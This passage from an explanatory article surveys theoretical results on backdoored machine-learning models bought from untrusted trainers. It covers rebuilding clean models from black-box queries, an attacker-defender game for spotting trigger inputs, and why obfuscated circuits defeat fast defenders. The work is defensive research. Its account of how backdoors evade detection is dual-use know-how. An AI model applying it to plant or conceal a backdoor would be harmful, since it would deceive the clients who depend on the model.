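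For polynomial formulas of degree $d$, the client needs $d+1$ points on the line instead of two, and the errors grow by a factor of up to about $(nd^2)^d$, ignoring constants.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to build a complete clean model in some cases. If every input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s, any function of it is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, such as $x_1x_4x_7$. Suppose every product that appears in the correct function has a sizeable weight. A sufficiently accurate model must then also give these products noticeable weights, whatever else the trainer did to it, because omitting one would make it inaccurate. A known algorithm finds these products by querying the model. The client then estimates their weights from its own labelled data and discards the delivered model.

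This time, total variation distance is used to protect the client. The method guarantees that the distribution of the client's final model is at a negligible distance from one that doesn't depend on the trainer's choices. It works for decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of the number of inputs, $n$. Researchers believe that no fast algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples alone, so the delivered model is a real help even though the client doesn't trust it. But that model must be very accurate, with an error rate of around $1/n^2$, or about one in 10,000 for 100 inputs.

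A client with black-box access can use any of these methods, because none requires the weights or a specification of the training. But the client has to know that the correct answers are close to a function of the right type, and it has to know the distribution of the inputs, which is uniform in all the main theorems. The bank can measure its classifier's accuracy, but it has no reason to think that creditworthiness is nearly linear or that its applicants are spread evenly over all possible applications. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

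### Recognising a triggering input

A client might also accept that it can't tell whether the model has a backdoor, and instead check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some class of functions. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must find another function $f^*$ in the same class that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either a full description of $f$ and an ordinary random input, or a full description of $f^*$ and the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

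The defender can train a replacement. It draws a modest number of random inputs, labels them with the function it received and uses them to train a new function from the same class. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains none of the inputs on which the backdoored function misbehaves. The training data then contains no examples of the backdoor, so the new function will probably answer $x^*$ as a function without the backdoor would. The defender repeats this many times and reports a backdoor if most of the new functions disagree with the one it received on $x^*$.

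How well this works depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but can't divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. The probability that their strategy fails is at most about $15\varepsilon$ times the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that limit is 1.5%.

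A function that behaves normally almost everywhere and strangely at one point must be unusual for its class, and a defender who has that point can notice this. A rare trigger therefore makes the defender's task easier, whereas in tests on held-out data it protects the attacker.

The unlimited strategy takes far too long in general. A fast strategy exists for every class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is none for the class of all logic circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can obfuscate such a circuit so that no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing. A client who had ordered a plain network could reject the obfuscated circuit just by looking at it, as with the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues.

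For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender needs to run the tree only once on each input. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf after 20 questions with probability $2^{-20}$, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes that deep. If a backdoor affects at most one input in three trillion, the honest and backdoored trees must together ask more than 40 questions about the trigger. The honest tree rarely asks more than 20, so the backdoored tree must ask more than 20. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs too many.

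Nobody has found a comparably simple check for neural networks. Christiano and colleagues hope that defenders can learn to examine how a model arrives at an answer, but they give an example of a backdoored logical formula in which every part receives only common combinations of inputs. Checking individual parts for unusual activity would not detect this backdoor.

The game also differs from the bank's situation because its trigger is chosen at random, whereas Snoogle can design its alterations to suit the model it has built. Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger because an attacker who chose it could make the honest and backdoored cases look exactly alike. Their results therefore don't guarantee that the bank could recognise an altered application, even if the classifier is simple.

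They suggest that knowing how a model was made can help. In their obfuscated circuit, a defender who had the secret number from which the attacker built the function could easily recognise the trigger. A client who receives only the finished model lacks such information, but may get some of it if they also supply the random numbers and demand a log.

### Clients who also buy expertise

Companies that outsource training because they lack expertise don't specify the procedure, so they can't choose its seed or have another provider repeat its steps. A cryptographic proof would show only that the trainer followed its own procedure, which might be designed to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of outsourcing considerably harder than outsourcing the computation alone and leave it to future work.

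Such a company could ask one firm to write the specification and another to train the model. The second firm would then have to follow instructions it didn't write, and the client could use all the checks described here on that firm's work. But the client would have to trust the first firm, which could put a backdoor into the architecture. The client could hire a third firm to review the design, but would have no design of its own to compare it with.

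If the company leaves everything to one trainer, it can still smooth the model or use oblivious defence, since neither requires a specification. But smoothing requires a limit on how far customers can alter their inputs, and oblivious defence requires knowledge of what the correct answers look like. A company that buys expertise because it doesn't understand the problem is unlikely to have that knowledge.
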